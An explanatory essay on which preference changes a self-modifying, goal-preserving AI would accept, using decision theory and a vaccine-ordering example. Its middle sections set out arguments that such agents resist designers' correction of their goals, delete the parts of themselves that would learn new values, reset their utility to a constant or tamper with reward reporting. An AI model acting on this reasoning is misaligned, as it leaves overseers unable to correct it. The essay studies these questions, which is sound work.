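# Which preference changes a goal-preserving AI should accept when it modifies itself

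## Preferences, goals and three sources of change

A goal-directed AI system chooses actions by how well it expects them to serve a goal, such as winning a game or stopping an epidemic. If the system can modify itself, it could also change its goals. The common view is that it would keep them, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future self still works towards it, as the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008. This is called goal preservation.

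Stated this broadly, the view doesn't distinguish between quite different kinds of preference change. A woman who hears a storm warning and cancels a sailing trip now prefers to stay at home, but she likes sailing as much as she ever did. Her brother has stopped enjoying the sea, which is a deeper change. Philosophers who study preference change separate such cases, and the distinction matters for predicting which changes a self-modifying AI would allow and for deciding which it should allow. Drawing it requires a few terms, mostly from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants.

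### Preference, credence and utility

A preference is an attitude by which an agent ranks one option or outcome above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because each belongs to an agent, so "Ada prefers tea to coffee" is a different claim from "tea is better than coffee". They are comparative because they rank options against each other, so "tea is good" does not express a preference. An agent that ranks two options equally is indifferent between them.

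Philosophers disagree about whether machines can have preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, mentalists take preferences to be states of mind, and so distinguish humans, who have them, from machines, whose choices may merely follow the same pattern. Functionalists identify a preference by its role in producing behaviour, so they hold that a machine has preferences if the best theory of its behaviour has to attribute them to it. The theory of preference change does not have to settle whether machines have minds, but it does need something in the machine to function as a belief and something else to function as an evaluation, since a change in either can change what the machine chooses.

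An agent seldom knows what its options will lead to. Its credence in a claim is the probability it assigns to that claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* uses the word for how strongly someone believes something. For example, a speaker may be nearly certain that she is alive but much less confident that her talk next month will go well.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. Bentham and Mill used "utility" for pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use the number only to record preference, so an agent that cares about nothing except the welfare of strangers has a utility function just as a miser does. Credences and utilities together give the expected utility of an act, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as a weighted average:

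EU(a) = Σ Pₐ(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o. Pₐ(o) is the probability of outcome o, supposing the agent performs act a, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. According to expected utility theory, the agent should choose the act with the highest total.

The encyclopedia's example is a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. If staying dry while carrying an umbrella has a utility of 5, getting wet 0, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella now has the higher expected utility, 4.4 to 4. An agent's values can therefore change enough to alter its choices without changing how it ranks the outcomes, because the size of the gaps between utilities also matters. Some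 changes to the numbers don't change the agent's values at all. Doubling every utility, or adding 7 to each, leaves every choice the same.

### A choice between two vaccines

Suppose an AI agent has to order one of two vaccines before an outbreak, and nobody yet knows which of two strains will spread. The agent assigns credence 0.6 to strain X and 0.4 to strain Y. Its utility function is the number of lives saved.

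| | Strain X (0.6) | Strain Y (0.4) | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine A | 100 | 20 | 68 |
| Vaccine B | 40 | 90 | 60 |

For vaccine A the sum is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68. For vaccine B it is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 90 = 60. The agent therefore prefers A, even though B would save 70 more people if strain Y spreads. A's lead of eight expected lives depends on the credences at the top of the table and on the decision to count only lives.

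So the preference for A over B is a derived preference, one that rests on more fundamental preferences together with beliefs. Ask why the agent prefers A and there is an answer: it prefers saving more lives to saving fewer, and it thinks strain X the likelier threat. Ask why it prefers saving more lives and, if the utility function is the whole story, the answers run out. That preference is fundamental, which is to say that it does not rest on any other preference together with beliefs. (Philosophers also say "extrinsic" and "intrinsic" for roughly the same pair.)

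A lottery example shows the difference with less arithmetic. Someone offers a friend her choice of two tickets, and she is indifferent between them. Then she learns that the one on the left is the winning ticket, and she prefers it. She wanted to win all along, and that older preference, together with the news, fully explains her new preference between the tickets.

A preference that is fundamental for one agent may be derived for another. Suppose a second vaccine agent's only fundamental preference is to do as the health ministry wishes, and it prefers saving more lives because it believes the ministry wants that. Ordinarily, both agents order vaccine A. If the ministry announced that it now cared more about cost, only the second agent would give cost more weight.

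Learning something can also change a fundamental preference, and such a change does not count as derived merely because information triggered it. A sociable man who reads in a letter that a close friend has died may lose his taste for company. The letter causes the change, as a blow to the head might, without giving him a reason to think parties are less enjoyable than he had supposed. In the ticket example, the news does give the friend a reason to take the left hand.

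The distinction also affects how one can criticise a preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, followers of David Hume hold that one can criticise a derived preference by showing that it rests on a false belief, but a fundamental preference only by showing that it is inconsistent with the agent's others. If they are right, better evidence about the strains could show that the agent was wrong to prefer vaccine A, but not that it was wrong to care about lives.

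### Self-modification and retraining

Training a present-day language model adjusts its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it responds. Retraining changes those weights through further training. In self-modification, an agent changes its own code, weights, instructions or successor. Self-modification is by definition the agent's choice, whereas developers usually start retraining, with or without the model's agreement. If a model starts a training run on itself, the run is both retraining and self-modification.

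*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines self-modification formally. At every step, the agent chooses an ordinary action in the world, such as a chess move, together with either the policy (the rule that selects an action given everything that has happened so far) or the utility function it will have at the next step. An agent that leaves itself unchanged chooses its current policy or utility function again. Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification, because a program that improves with experience may be following one fixed policy that already covers how to respond to experience. Accidental changes do count, and one of the paper's examples is a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer. The paper does not consider changes that someone else, such as the agent's creator, makes to the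 agent.

Working systems now do some of this. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) describes an agent that rewrites the source code running it, including the system prompt (the standing instructions that the underlying language model receives). That model's weights stay frozen. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a 27-billion-parameter model edit its weights directly. They gave the model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and tools that let it read and overwrite its weights but blocked any form of training. The researchers report that its best edit raised accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points.

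In the sessions behind that figure, software tested each finished edit once on reserved problems, and the model then submitted the edit or withdrew it. It withdrew in five of the first eight sessions. The model was making a choice about its own weights, but a narrow one, because nobody asked whether it wanted different preferences. Fan and colleagues had set the task, which was to lose fewer answers to a particular kind of failure without lowering accuracy, and success meant solving more problems.

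Other methods come closer to self-modification. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes work that trains models on their own solutions, after a checker or the model itself has filtered or scored them. The model supplies the training data and may even grade it, but that is different from deciding to do the training.

A self-modification can also leave an agent's goals untouched. Everitt and colleagues mention changes that save computing time and keep behaviour essentially the same. For example, the vaccine agent could rewrite its arithmetic routines to run faster and still order vaccine A. Cases where it would order something else are harder, because one has to know what caused the difference.

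### Three sources of change

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts models of preference change into three classes. Doxastic models explain a new preference by new beliefs. Time-preference models refer only to the time between when the agent has the preference and when the outcome arrives. Valuational models explain a new preference by a change in the agent's basic evaluations.

Belief-driven change belongs in the first class. In this kind of change, new credences alter the derived preferences but not the utility function. For example, a laboratory report that made strain Y look more probable could change the vaccine agent's preference from A to B.

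Standpoint change comes from a new position in time or identity, with the rule of evaluation unchanged. The term extends the encyclopedia's time-preference class to cover who is judging as well as when. The encyclopedia connects time and identity when it discusses whether it is rational to care less about later goods. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that a person is a succession of overlapping selves, connected to varying degrees by memory, physical continuity and similarity of character. If he was right, caring less about one's own distant future may be as reasonable as caring less about another person. The extension to identity is even more natural for software, because operators can copy a program and run the copy elsewhere. If the vaccine agent's rule favoured the town in which it was running, a copy installed in another town could order a different vaccine by the same rule.

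Evaluative change alters the agent's fundamental preferences or utility function. If the agent came to value a child's life more than an adult's, and vaccine B protected children better, it could switch to B without learning anything new about the strains.

Some economists, following a 1977 paper by George Stigler and Gary Becker, doubt that evaluative change is needed to explain behaviour, since new information, prices and incomes might account for what looks like a change of taste. The source of a change is also distinct from who made it. The vaccine agent might edit its own utility function, which would be both a self-modification and an evaluative change. Its developers might instead retrain it on newer medical data, hoping to change only its beliefs. Because weights aren't labelled as beliefs or values, the retraining could change its values too.

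### Two meanings of "should accept"

Saying that an agent should accept a change can mean that the change is not a loss when judged by the agent's present goals. To settle this, we need to know the agent's utility function and credences and work out what would follow from the change, but we don't need to know whether its goals are good. It can also mean that designers should build the agent to accept the change. That depends on the designers' purposes and on the chance that they made a mistake when they wrote down the goals.

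A loss by the agent's own goals is easy to confuse with a loss for its designers, because the two coincide in a well-behaved theoretical case. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function, and they assume for this purpose that the function properly captures what people want from the agent. Under that assumption, any loss by the agent's goals is also a loss for its designers. But they note that if the initial utility function is wrong, the designers may want to change it, and an agent that foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its current function will resist.

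Suppose the designers of the vaccine agent realise in the second week that they forgot about severe side effects. They want to retrain it to weigh these against lives saved. The change is a loss by the agent's present goals, because a successor with the corrected function would sometimes pass over the vaccine that saves the most lives. The designers have good reason to want an agent that lets them proceed. Such an agent is called corrigible, meaning that it does not resist correction of its goals by those authorised to correct them. The accurate laboratory report raises no such conflict, because it helps the agent choose better by its own measure, and the designers also want the agent to read it.

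An agent may also accept a change that its designers would forbid. Suppose the designers had foreseen that they might forget something, and had made the agent's utility function adjust as it learned more about what they wanted. Everitt and colleagues observe that an agent which judges the future by its current utility function would then have an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. The vaccine agent currently counts only lives, so it has good reason to make sure it still does next month. The quickest way is to delete the part of itself that would have found out about the side effects.

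## Why an agent would keep its goals

The vaccine agent would protect its utility function without being told to, and only because doing so saves more lives. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that almost any sufficiently advanced AI system would reason this way, whatever its goal. He called the resulting tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pointed out that the word can mislead because it suggests an urge. We wouldn't say that people have a drive to file tax returns, for example, even though filing them serves most people's goals.

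### From self-improvement to goal protection

Omohundro starts from a system that pursues some goal and can alter itself. The system has a reason to improve itself, since a more capable version would achieve more of the goal. To improve itself well, it has to understand how it works.

A system that improves itself also has a reason to make its goals precise. In *AGI 08 talk the basic AI drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009), Omohundro imagines a chess-playing machine that is also supposed to play checkers. Before it acts, it must decide which game to play, so it needs a way to compare their value, such as a utility function. The system will then try to maximise expected utility, like the rational agent of economics.

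A system that chooses by expected utility uses its current utility function to evaluate every option, including a change to that function. Omohundro's *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would end up playing less chess. Omohundro concludes that almost all systems would protect their utility functions from modification, and would also guard against corruption of whatever they use to measure utility.

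The claim about utility functions is the easiest part of this to doubt. No engineer has written one into a present-day language model, and it is unclear whether self-improvement would push such a model towards having one. Bostrom's argument doesn't rely on that claim, only on the point that an agent serves its final goals, the ones it pursues for their own sake, better if it still has them later. He calls keeping these goals "goal-content integrity". He thinks that for software it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself exactly has little reason to mind losing one copy as long as something keeps pursuing the same goal.

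### What a change of values costs

Suppose someone proposes to edit the vaccine agent before it places its order. The edit would make it subtract 20 from vaccine A's score for side effects, which do not affect its scores now. A would then score 48 instead of 68. B would still score 60, so the edited agent would order B.

The present agent has to decide whether to allow this. It predicts that the edited agent would order B, which is worth 60 by the present function. If it refuses the edit, it will order A, which is worth 68. Accepting the edit would therefore lose 8 lives in expectation, so the agent refuses. It uses the score of 48 only to predict what the edited agent would do.

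The size of an edit is therefore a poor guide to how much the agent would lose by it. Subtracting 5 from A would leave it ahead, 63 to 60, so the agent would lose nothing in this decision. Subtracting 2,000 would cause a loss of 8, the same as subtracting 20. The loss depends on whether the edit changes a choice and on how much worse the new choice is by the present function. An agent with many decisions ahead of it would still object to subtracting 5, because sooner or later vaccine A will lead some rival by less than 5.

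Now suppose nobody edits the agent, but a laboratory report lowers its credence in strain X to 0.4 and raises its credence in strain Y to 0.6. Vaccine A is now worth 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 20 = 52, and vaccine B is worth 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 90 = 70. The agent switches to B, just as the edited agent would have. This time the switch is a gain of 18 expected lives under the agent's utility function.

So the argument gives the agent a reason to protect its utility function but not its preference for A over B. Bostrom explicitly applies the argument only to final goals, and expects an intelligent agent to change its subgoals routinely as it learns. The agent has a reason to keep its derived preferences open to change. If a technician offered to make its preference for A permanent, it should refuse, because it would otherwise keep ordering A after a report like this one and lose those 18 lives.

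### When changing a goal serves it

Omohundro wrote "almost all systems" because he allowed exceptions. According to Self-Aware Systems, a system may agree to change its goals if it is convinced that refusing would very likely be worse for its current goals. A system that had become very poor might accept payment to add a marketer's products to its goals. A defeated military system would rather be modified and keep some of its original goals than be completely destroyed, and a criminal system might agree to "rehabilitation" for similar reasons. If the vaccine agent's only alternative to the side-effects edit is a shutdown in which nobody orders any vaccine, accepting the edit is worth 60 and refusing it is worth 0.

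Bostrom adds cases in which nobody has to threaten the agent, including bargains. Suppose a supplier will send the vaccine agent extra doses this month, enough to save 30 lives, in return for a payment next month out of money that would otherwise save 5. Once the doses have arrived, an agent that counts only lives will do better by keeping the money, if it expects no further dealings with the supplier. A supplier who can inspect the agent's code will foresee this and send nothing. But if the agent rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 50 lives, and lets the supplier check, the supplier will send the doses. The change saves 25 more lives on balance, so it is an improvement by the original utility function.

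Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. They argue that an artificial general intelligence dealing with other agents could have reason to modify its utility function to cooperate, bargain, make threats or resist blackmail. They suggest that in a sufficiently competitive environment, such systems might even converge on nearly the same utility function. This would be a large exception to goal preservation, because it would apply to any system with powerful rivals.

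Other agents may also have preferences about an agent's goals, which gives it a reason to change those goals to satisfy or frustrate them. An agent may also have preferences about its own goals. Bostrom's example is an agent whose final goal is to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. He compares this with people who decide to have a child, knowing that they will come to value the child for its own sake, even though they may not much like children when they decide. A goal that permits its own correction would work similarly. Finally, goals take up storage and processing. If the vaccine agent's utility function contains a long clause about smallpox, which the world eradicated decades ago, the agent may do better to delete the clause and use the memory for something else.

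In all of these cases, the agent's goals have effects apart from its behaviour. The supplier reads the utility function, and the smallpox clause occupies memory even if the agent never uses it. Where only behaviour matters, an agent can usually get the benefit of a new goal by acting as if it had that goal. Bostrom makes this point about evidential decision theory, on which an agent favours the acts it would be gladdest to learn it had performed. Such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal because doing so would be evidence that similar agents elsewhere were doing the same. But he notes that it could get the same result by keeping its goals and choosing at each moment as an altruist would.

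### Three ways to evaluate a future self

Omohundro's argument assumes that the agent predicts what its edited self would do and judges the result by its present goals. Everitt and colleagues show how much depends on this by comparing three kinds of agent, two of which lack one or both of these habits. The agents differ in their value functions, which give the expected worth of an action paired with a choice of next utility function. Slightly simplified, these are:

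Hedonistic: E_now[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₖ₊₁ ]

Ignorant: E_now[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ ]

Realistic: E_later[ Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ × uₜ ]

Each sum runs over the steps k from the present step t onwards. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later utility count for less. The agent's current utility function is uₜ, and uₖ₊₁ is the one it will have installed by the end of step k. E_now is the expectation if the agent's current policy selects all later actions, and E_later is the expectation if whatever policy the agent has at the time selects them.

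A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. An ignorant agent judges the future by its present utility function but does not consider that a modified self would act differently. A realistic agent also uses its present function, but it takes this change in behavior into account.

Suppose we offer all three the side-effects edit, and then a second edit that would make every outcome score 100, the highest score possible. After the second edit, an agent would no longer care which vaccine it ordered, so assume it would toss a coin. Under its present function, the toss is worth 64, halfway between 68 and 60.

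| Agent | Value of no edit | Value of the side-effects edit | Value of the edit that scores everything 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 68 | 60 | 100 |
| Ignorant | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| Realistic | 68 | 60 | 64 |

The hedonistic agent refuses the side-effects edit only because it would lower the agent's scores. The agent would add 20 to vaccine A's score for no reason, raising it to 88, and would prefer an edit that scores everything 100. Everitt and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for a hedonistic agent to install the function that gives every outcome the maximum utility. Their example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and is rewarded for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command to reset its utility function to a constant 1. After that, chess no longer matters to it, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving so that nobody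 can change the function back.

The ignorant agent is indifferent between modifications to its utility function. It assumes that it will order A tomorrow whatever it changes today, so every row of the calculation comes to 68. Everitt and colleagues prove that an ignorant agent always assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in the modification they make at a given step. This indifference is dangerous because the agent may choose a disastrous modification over a harmless one.

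The realistic agent refuses both edits. It would also decline to type the chess agent's command, since a future self that gets the maximum score for any move will win fewer games. More generally, Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal by the realistic value function, every policy it later installs will choose actions that are just as good, by the initial utility function, as those the initial policy would have chosen.

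The proof begins with an agent about to install a policy that would act worse than the original after some observation. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so installing that policy has a strictly lower expected value than keeping the old one. An optimal agent therefore does not install it. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent cannot drift into bad behaviour through a series of modifications that each look harmless. It may still modify itself, but only in ways that do not lower expected value. Bill Hibbard had already shown in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, but this is true of ignorant agents too. The newer theorem covers all optimal policies, however they break ties.

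The theorem needs strong assumptions. The agent must know what each modification would do, and its initial policy must be exactly optimal, so the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent that optimises only roughly. The guarantee also covers only the situations that the agent reaches. A later policy may contain terrible instructions for situations that the agent's choices prevent.

Everitt and colleagues also assume that neither the agent's utility function nor its beliefs about what it will observe depend on its modifications. They describe the assumption about beliefs as mainly technical, but it rules out nearly all of Omohundro's and Bostrom's exceptions. For example, it rules out the supplier who reads the agent's code and then sends the doses, because the supplier is responding to a modification. The assumption about utility rules out a desire to become compassionate, because a utility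 function that includes this desire depends on the agent's modifications. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the exceptions, since its assumptions exclude them.

The result from Everitt and colleagues also does not establish everything that Omohundro claimed. He expected systems to protect their measurements of utility as well as the utility function. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports its reward, since its utility function is to receive reward. They also note a problem for learning. Designers often make an agent try actions that look inferior so that it can discover errors in its beliefs. Each such experiment lowers expected utility by the agent's current beliefs, so a realistic agent may modify itself to stop experimenting, which would preserve its goals but might leave it pursuing them with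 false beliefs.

### The timing problem

An agent that plans with its goals can be expected to keep them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, reject the further claim that giving them up would be irrational. They distinguish means-rationality, which is about taking the means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is about whether the ends themselves are reasonable. Bostrom can't appeal to ends-rationality, because he holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. Any rational requirement to preserve goals would therefore have to come from means-rationality.

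To see why they think it does not, suppose that the vaccine agent can place its order only on Tuesday. On Monday evening it learns that, unless it presses a button, a faulty update will change its utility function overnight so that it no longer counts lives saved. The agent does not press the button, and on Tuesday it orders nothing. On Monday it had the goal but could not yet order anything, and by Tuesday it no longer had the goal. They call this a timing problem because there seems to be no time at which the agent both has the goal and fails to take the means to it.

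The argument fits a popular view of what means-rationality demands. On the "wide-scope" approach, as Way, in *Defending the Wide-Scope Approach to Instrumental Reason*, formulates it, the requirement is either to intend the necessary means to an end or else not to intend the end. A woman who intends to run a marathon, believes that she has to train for it, and does not intend to train is violating the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* lists three ways for someone like her to comply: she can intend to train, give up the marathon, or stop believing that training is necessary. If giving up an end is a way of satisfying the rule, the rule can hardly forbid it. (Critics of the wide-scope approach object that it treats the three ways too much alike, since dropping an inconvenient belief seems less rational than dropping the marathon.)

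When the paper appeared, several readers replied that the agent's mistake happens on Monday. It still wants to save lives then, and it knows that it will not order a vaccine unless it keeps wanting to. Keeping the goal is therefore a necessary means to achieving it, and the agent rejects that means. The paper already addresses this reply, which it calls the delay objection. It accepts that depriving one's future self of the means to one's ends is normally irrational. But it makes an exception where the means is keeping the goal, because the agent can then fail only after it has stopped having the goal, and so it never fails by the standards it holds at the time.

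One critic answered that an agent is irrational because it neglects the means to its end, not because it fails to achieve the end. A climber who burns her only rope the night before a climb she still intends to make is irrational that night, even if a stranger lends her another rope in the morning. Likewise, the vaccine agent is irrational on Monday evening if it still has the goal, sees that the button is necessary and decides not to press it. This seems right, and it means the timing problem arises in fewer cases. If an agent drops a goal without first deciding to let it go, it may never neglect the means while it still has the goal, so it may not violate means-rationality.

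Other readers suspected that the two sides meant different things by a goal. An agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to mind what it will want afterwards. If two actions produce ten paperclips each, and one also turns the agent into a baker of cakes, an agent that counts only those ten paperclips will be indifferent between them. An agent that counts paperclips over its whole lifetime will care which action it takes. Southan replied that the argument did not assume such short-sightedness, and that it concerned whether abandoning a goal is irrational, not what any agent would do. Some of his critics thought this made the word "goal" meaningless, because an agent that does not mind the prospect of failing to achieve something does not seem to have it as a goal.

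Some desires do fit his description. A smoker who takes a pill to end his craving for cigarettes does not act against that desire, because he wanted cigarettes only on the condition that he would go on wanting them. Few people want their children to be safe only on the condition that they will go on wanting it. The timing argument is persuasive for an AI whose goals resemble the smoker's. The vaccine agent's goal is different because its utility function counts the lives saved next month whether or not the agent still cares about them then.

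The two sides agree on more than the paper's title suggests. Southan accepted that keeping a goal normally makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and that keeping it is usually rational. This is enough to predict that an agent that plans ahead and ranks its options by its present goals will press the button. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues is a prediction of this kind. They assume that the agent judges the future by its present utility function, show what follows, and call the good performance of such agents "nearly tautological".

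The timing problem casts doubt on the idea that any sufficiently intelligent agent, whatever its design, must protect its goals. Southan allowed that developers might well build systems whose goals lead them to protect those goals, but he observed that this needs more assumptions than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to make. One critic thought the assumptions were safe, arguing that people roughly do protect their goals and that nobody has a good plan for building very useful AI systems that don't. The obvious alternative is an agent that evaluates each future moment by the utility function it will have then. This produces the hedonistic agent, which would like to reset its goals to something trivially easy.

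### Agents with random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow asks how confident we should be that an agent will keep its goals if we know that it plans with its present goals but have no idea what they are. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and samples her desires at random from all possible desires. He represents them with a utility function over possible worlds, or complete ways for things to turn out. He assumes that we expect every world to satisfy her equally well, that her satisfaction with a world is as likely to be above that expectation as below it by any given amount, and that learning how much she likes one world gives us no information about how much she likes the others.

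Sia now chooses between keeping her desires and changing them. If she keeps them, she will later pick whichever of two prizes, a and b, she prefers. If she changes them, her new desires will make her pick a. Suppose first that she cares only about which prize she gets. Half the time she prefers a, so changing makes no difference to her. The other half she prefers b and would lose it by changing. She therefore never has a reason to change her desires and often has one to keep them.

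Gallow then allows Sia to care about whether her desires change as well as about the prize. She now compares three outcomes: keeping her desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, or changing them and getting a. Changing is best only if she values the third outcome more than both others, so Gallow concludes that she is more than 50% likely to keep her desires. If the three values also come from the same probability distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, and the probability that she keeps her desires is two-thirds. With nine prizes instead of two, it would be nine-tenths, provided that her new desires would still lead her to choose a single prize. The advantage of keeping her desires is that the present Sia can still choose among outcomes.

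This calculation assumes that Sia predicts what her future self will choose and takes the prediction as given, as the realistic agent does. Gallow notes that some agents might instead be able to bind their future selves to a plan. Such agents would lose less by changing their values. If the vaccine agent could irrevocably order vaccine A before the side-effects edit took effect, the edit would no longer lead to the loss of 8 lives in this decision.

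Gallow also gives a case in which Sia must change her goal to serve it. Her only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left. The best she can do is alternate, starting with the left, so that five of her first ten presses serve her original goal. If she refused ever to change her goal, she would never press the left button at all.

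He calls desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list of things that almost any agent would seek, which also includes survival, better technology and more resources. But his result shows only that an agent is more likely to keep its desires than to change them in one simple kind of decision. He cannot say how often a real system would face decisions of that kind, though he thinks the mechanism should carry over to many others. He also grants for the sake of argument that we should treat a superintelligence's desires as random, although training a system for a particular task may well make it more likely to want to do that task.

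Two times in three is far less than Omohundro's "almost all systems". Most of the gap comes from how Gallow samples desires. He lets Sia have desires about change itself that are as strong as her desires about the prizes, and as likely to favour change as to oppose it. An agent like the vaccine agent has no such desires. Its utility function counts only lives, so unless someone threatens it or offers it a bargain, it has no reason to accept a change that would make it save fewer.

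## Changes that come from new beliefs

A laboratory report can reverse the vaccine agent's preference without changing its utility function. Suppose the laboratory's test is unreliable, and points to Y 20% of the time when strain X is spreading and 70% of the time when strain Y is spreading. The result points to Y, so the agent lowers its credence in strain X from 0.6 to 0.3. Vaccine A is now worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44 expected lives, and vaccine B is worth 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 90 = 75.

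The agent preferred A by 8 lives before the result and prefers B by 31 after it. Whether the agent should welcome the new preference depends on how it arrived at 0.3.

### How evidence changes a preference

The standard rule for learning is classical conditioning. It applies when an agent becomes certain of some evidence E, and E is everything it has learned. The agent's new credence q in any claim C should then equal its old credence p in C on the supposition that E is true:

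q(C) = p(C | E) = p(C and E) / p(E)

Before the test, the agent gave a probability of 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 to strain X spreading and the test pointing to Y. It gave 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 to strain Y spreading and the test pointing to Y. The test therefore had a 0.40 chance of pointing to Y, and the probability of strain X given that result is 0.12 / 0.40 = 0.3.

Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, applies the same idea to preferences. He uses a decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which every claim has a desirability, a measure of how good it would be to learn that the claim is true. If v is the agent's old desirability function and w is its new one, then after it learns E:

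w(C) = v(C and E) − v(E) + v(T)

T is a claim that is true whatever happens, such as "it will rain or it won't". Learning T tells you nothing new, so its desirability is usually zero. To see why the formula subtracts v(E), suppose E is the claim that it will be sunny. Learning that there will be sunshine and a picnic is worth as much as learning that it will be sunny, plus then learning that there will be a picnic. The value of the picnic once the sunshine is certain is therefore the value of both minus the value of the sunshine.

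When the agent compares two vaccines, the last two terms are the same for each, so only the first matters. If it learned for certain that strain Y was spreading, it would compare 20 lives for A with 90 for B, the same comparison it made when it only supposed this. Bradley gives the example of a dinner guest who prefers to bring white wine if the hosts are serving fish and red if they are serving meat. Once he has phoned to ask, he adopts the preference he already had for that case.

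Defenders of conditioning argue that an agent committed to any other rule will accept a series of bets that each look fair to it but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers dispute how much this argument proves.

Evidence often leaves an agent uncertain. Suppose the laboratory's report arrives as a smudged scan. The agent thinks that the result says Y but can't be sure, and may be unable to state exactly what it saw. Jeffrey's rule, now called Jeffrey conditioning, covers this case. It starts from a set of possibilities E₁, E₂ and so on, exactly one of which is true, and from the new credences in them that the experience has produced:

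q(C) = Σ p(C | Eᵢ) × q(Eᵢ)

Here the possibilities are strains X and Y, and the scan moves their probabilities to 0.3 and 0.7. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.1 to schools having to close if strain X spreads, and 0.5 if strain Y does. Its credence that schools will close then rises from 0.26 to 0.38. If a sharper scan arrives later, the agent can undo the update, as long as neither strain's probability has dropped to zero. Classical conditioning does not allow this, because the agent is already certain of its evidence.

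Bradley's matching rule for preferences is:

w(C) = Σ v(C and Eᵢ) × q(Eᵢ | C) − k

Here k measures how much better or worse the news has made the world look overall. It is the same for every claim, so it doesn't affect which of two options ranks higher. Assuming ordering a vaccine is no evidence about which strain is spreading, A is now worth 44 − k and B is worth 75 − k.

New beliefs can affect a preference by changing what someone expects an option to cause, or by changing what they believe about conditions the option doesn't affect. A drinker who learns that red wine reduces the chance of a heart attack, and that white doesn't, may come to prefer red. Someone with hay fever who learns that the pollen count is low may come to prefer lunch outdoors, although lunch has no effect on pollen. The news about the strain would change a preference in the second way, and a report that half the doses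 of vaccine A had spoiled would change it in the first.

In all these cases the agent's conditional preferences stay the same, a requirement that Bradley calls rigidity. The vaccine agent prefers A by 60 lives on the supposition that strain X is spreading, and B by 70 on the supposition that strain Y is. The smudged scan changes neither figure, but the side-effects edit, which took 20 points off vaccine A, would have changed them to 40 and 90.

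*Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (2009) compares what three models of preference change hold fixed. Classical conditioning explains new preferences by new information, and holds the agent's prior beliefs and fundamental desires fixed. Jeffrey conditioning lets the prior beliefs change. Only generalised conditioning also lets the fundamental desires change.

### Why an agent accepts changes it cannot predict

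In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a decision. Torsell (2024) writes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it, and traces a version of the argument to a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson. The philosopher Frank Ramsey also proved the result before Good, in a note he left unpublished, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990).

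The unreliable laboratory test illustrates the proof. Before the result arrives, the agent can calculate each vaccine's value given each possible result. If the test points to strain X, the agent's credence in X will rise to 0.8. The test has a 0.6 chance of pointing to X, which happens to equal the agent's present credence in X.

| | Test points to X (0.6) | Test points to Y (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
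| Vaccine A | 84 | 44 | 68 |
| Vaccine B | 50 | 75 | 60 |
| Better vaccine for each result | 84 | 75 | 80.4 |

An agent that decides now must choose a whole row, so the best it can do is 68. An agent that waits can choose the better vaccine in each column. Whatever the result, its choice will be at least as good as A, so its average can't be lower than A's. The same is true for any number of options and results:

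max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e) ≤ Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)

Here a is an act and e is a possible result. The left side is the value of deciding now, and the right side is the value of deciding after seeing the result. They are equal only if one act is best whatever the result. Otherwise the information has positive value, which in this case is 12.4 lives.

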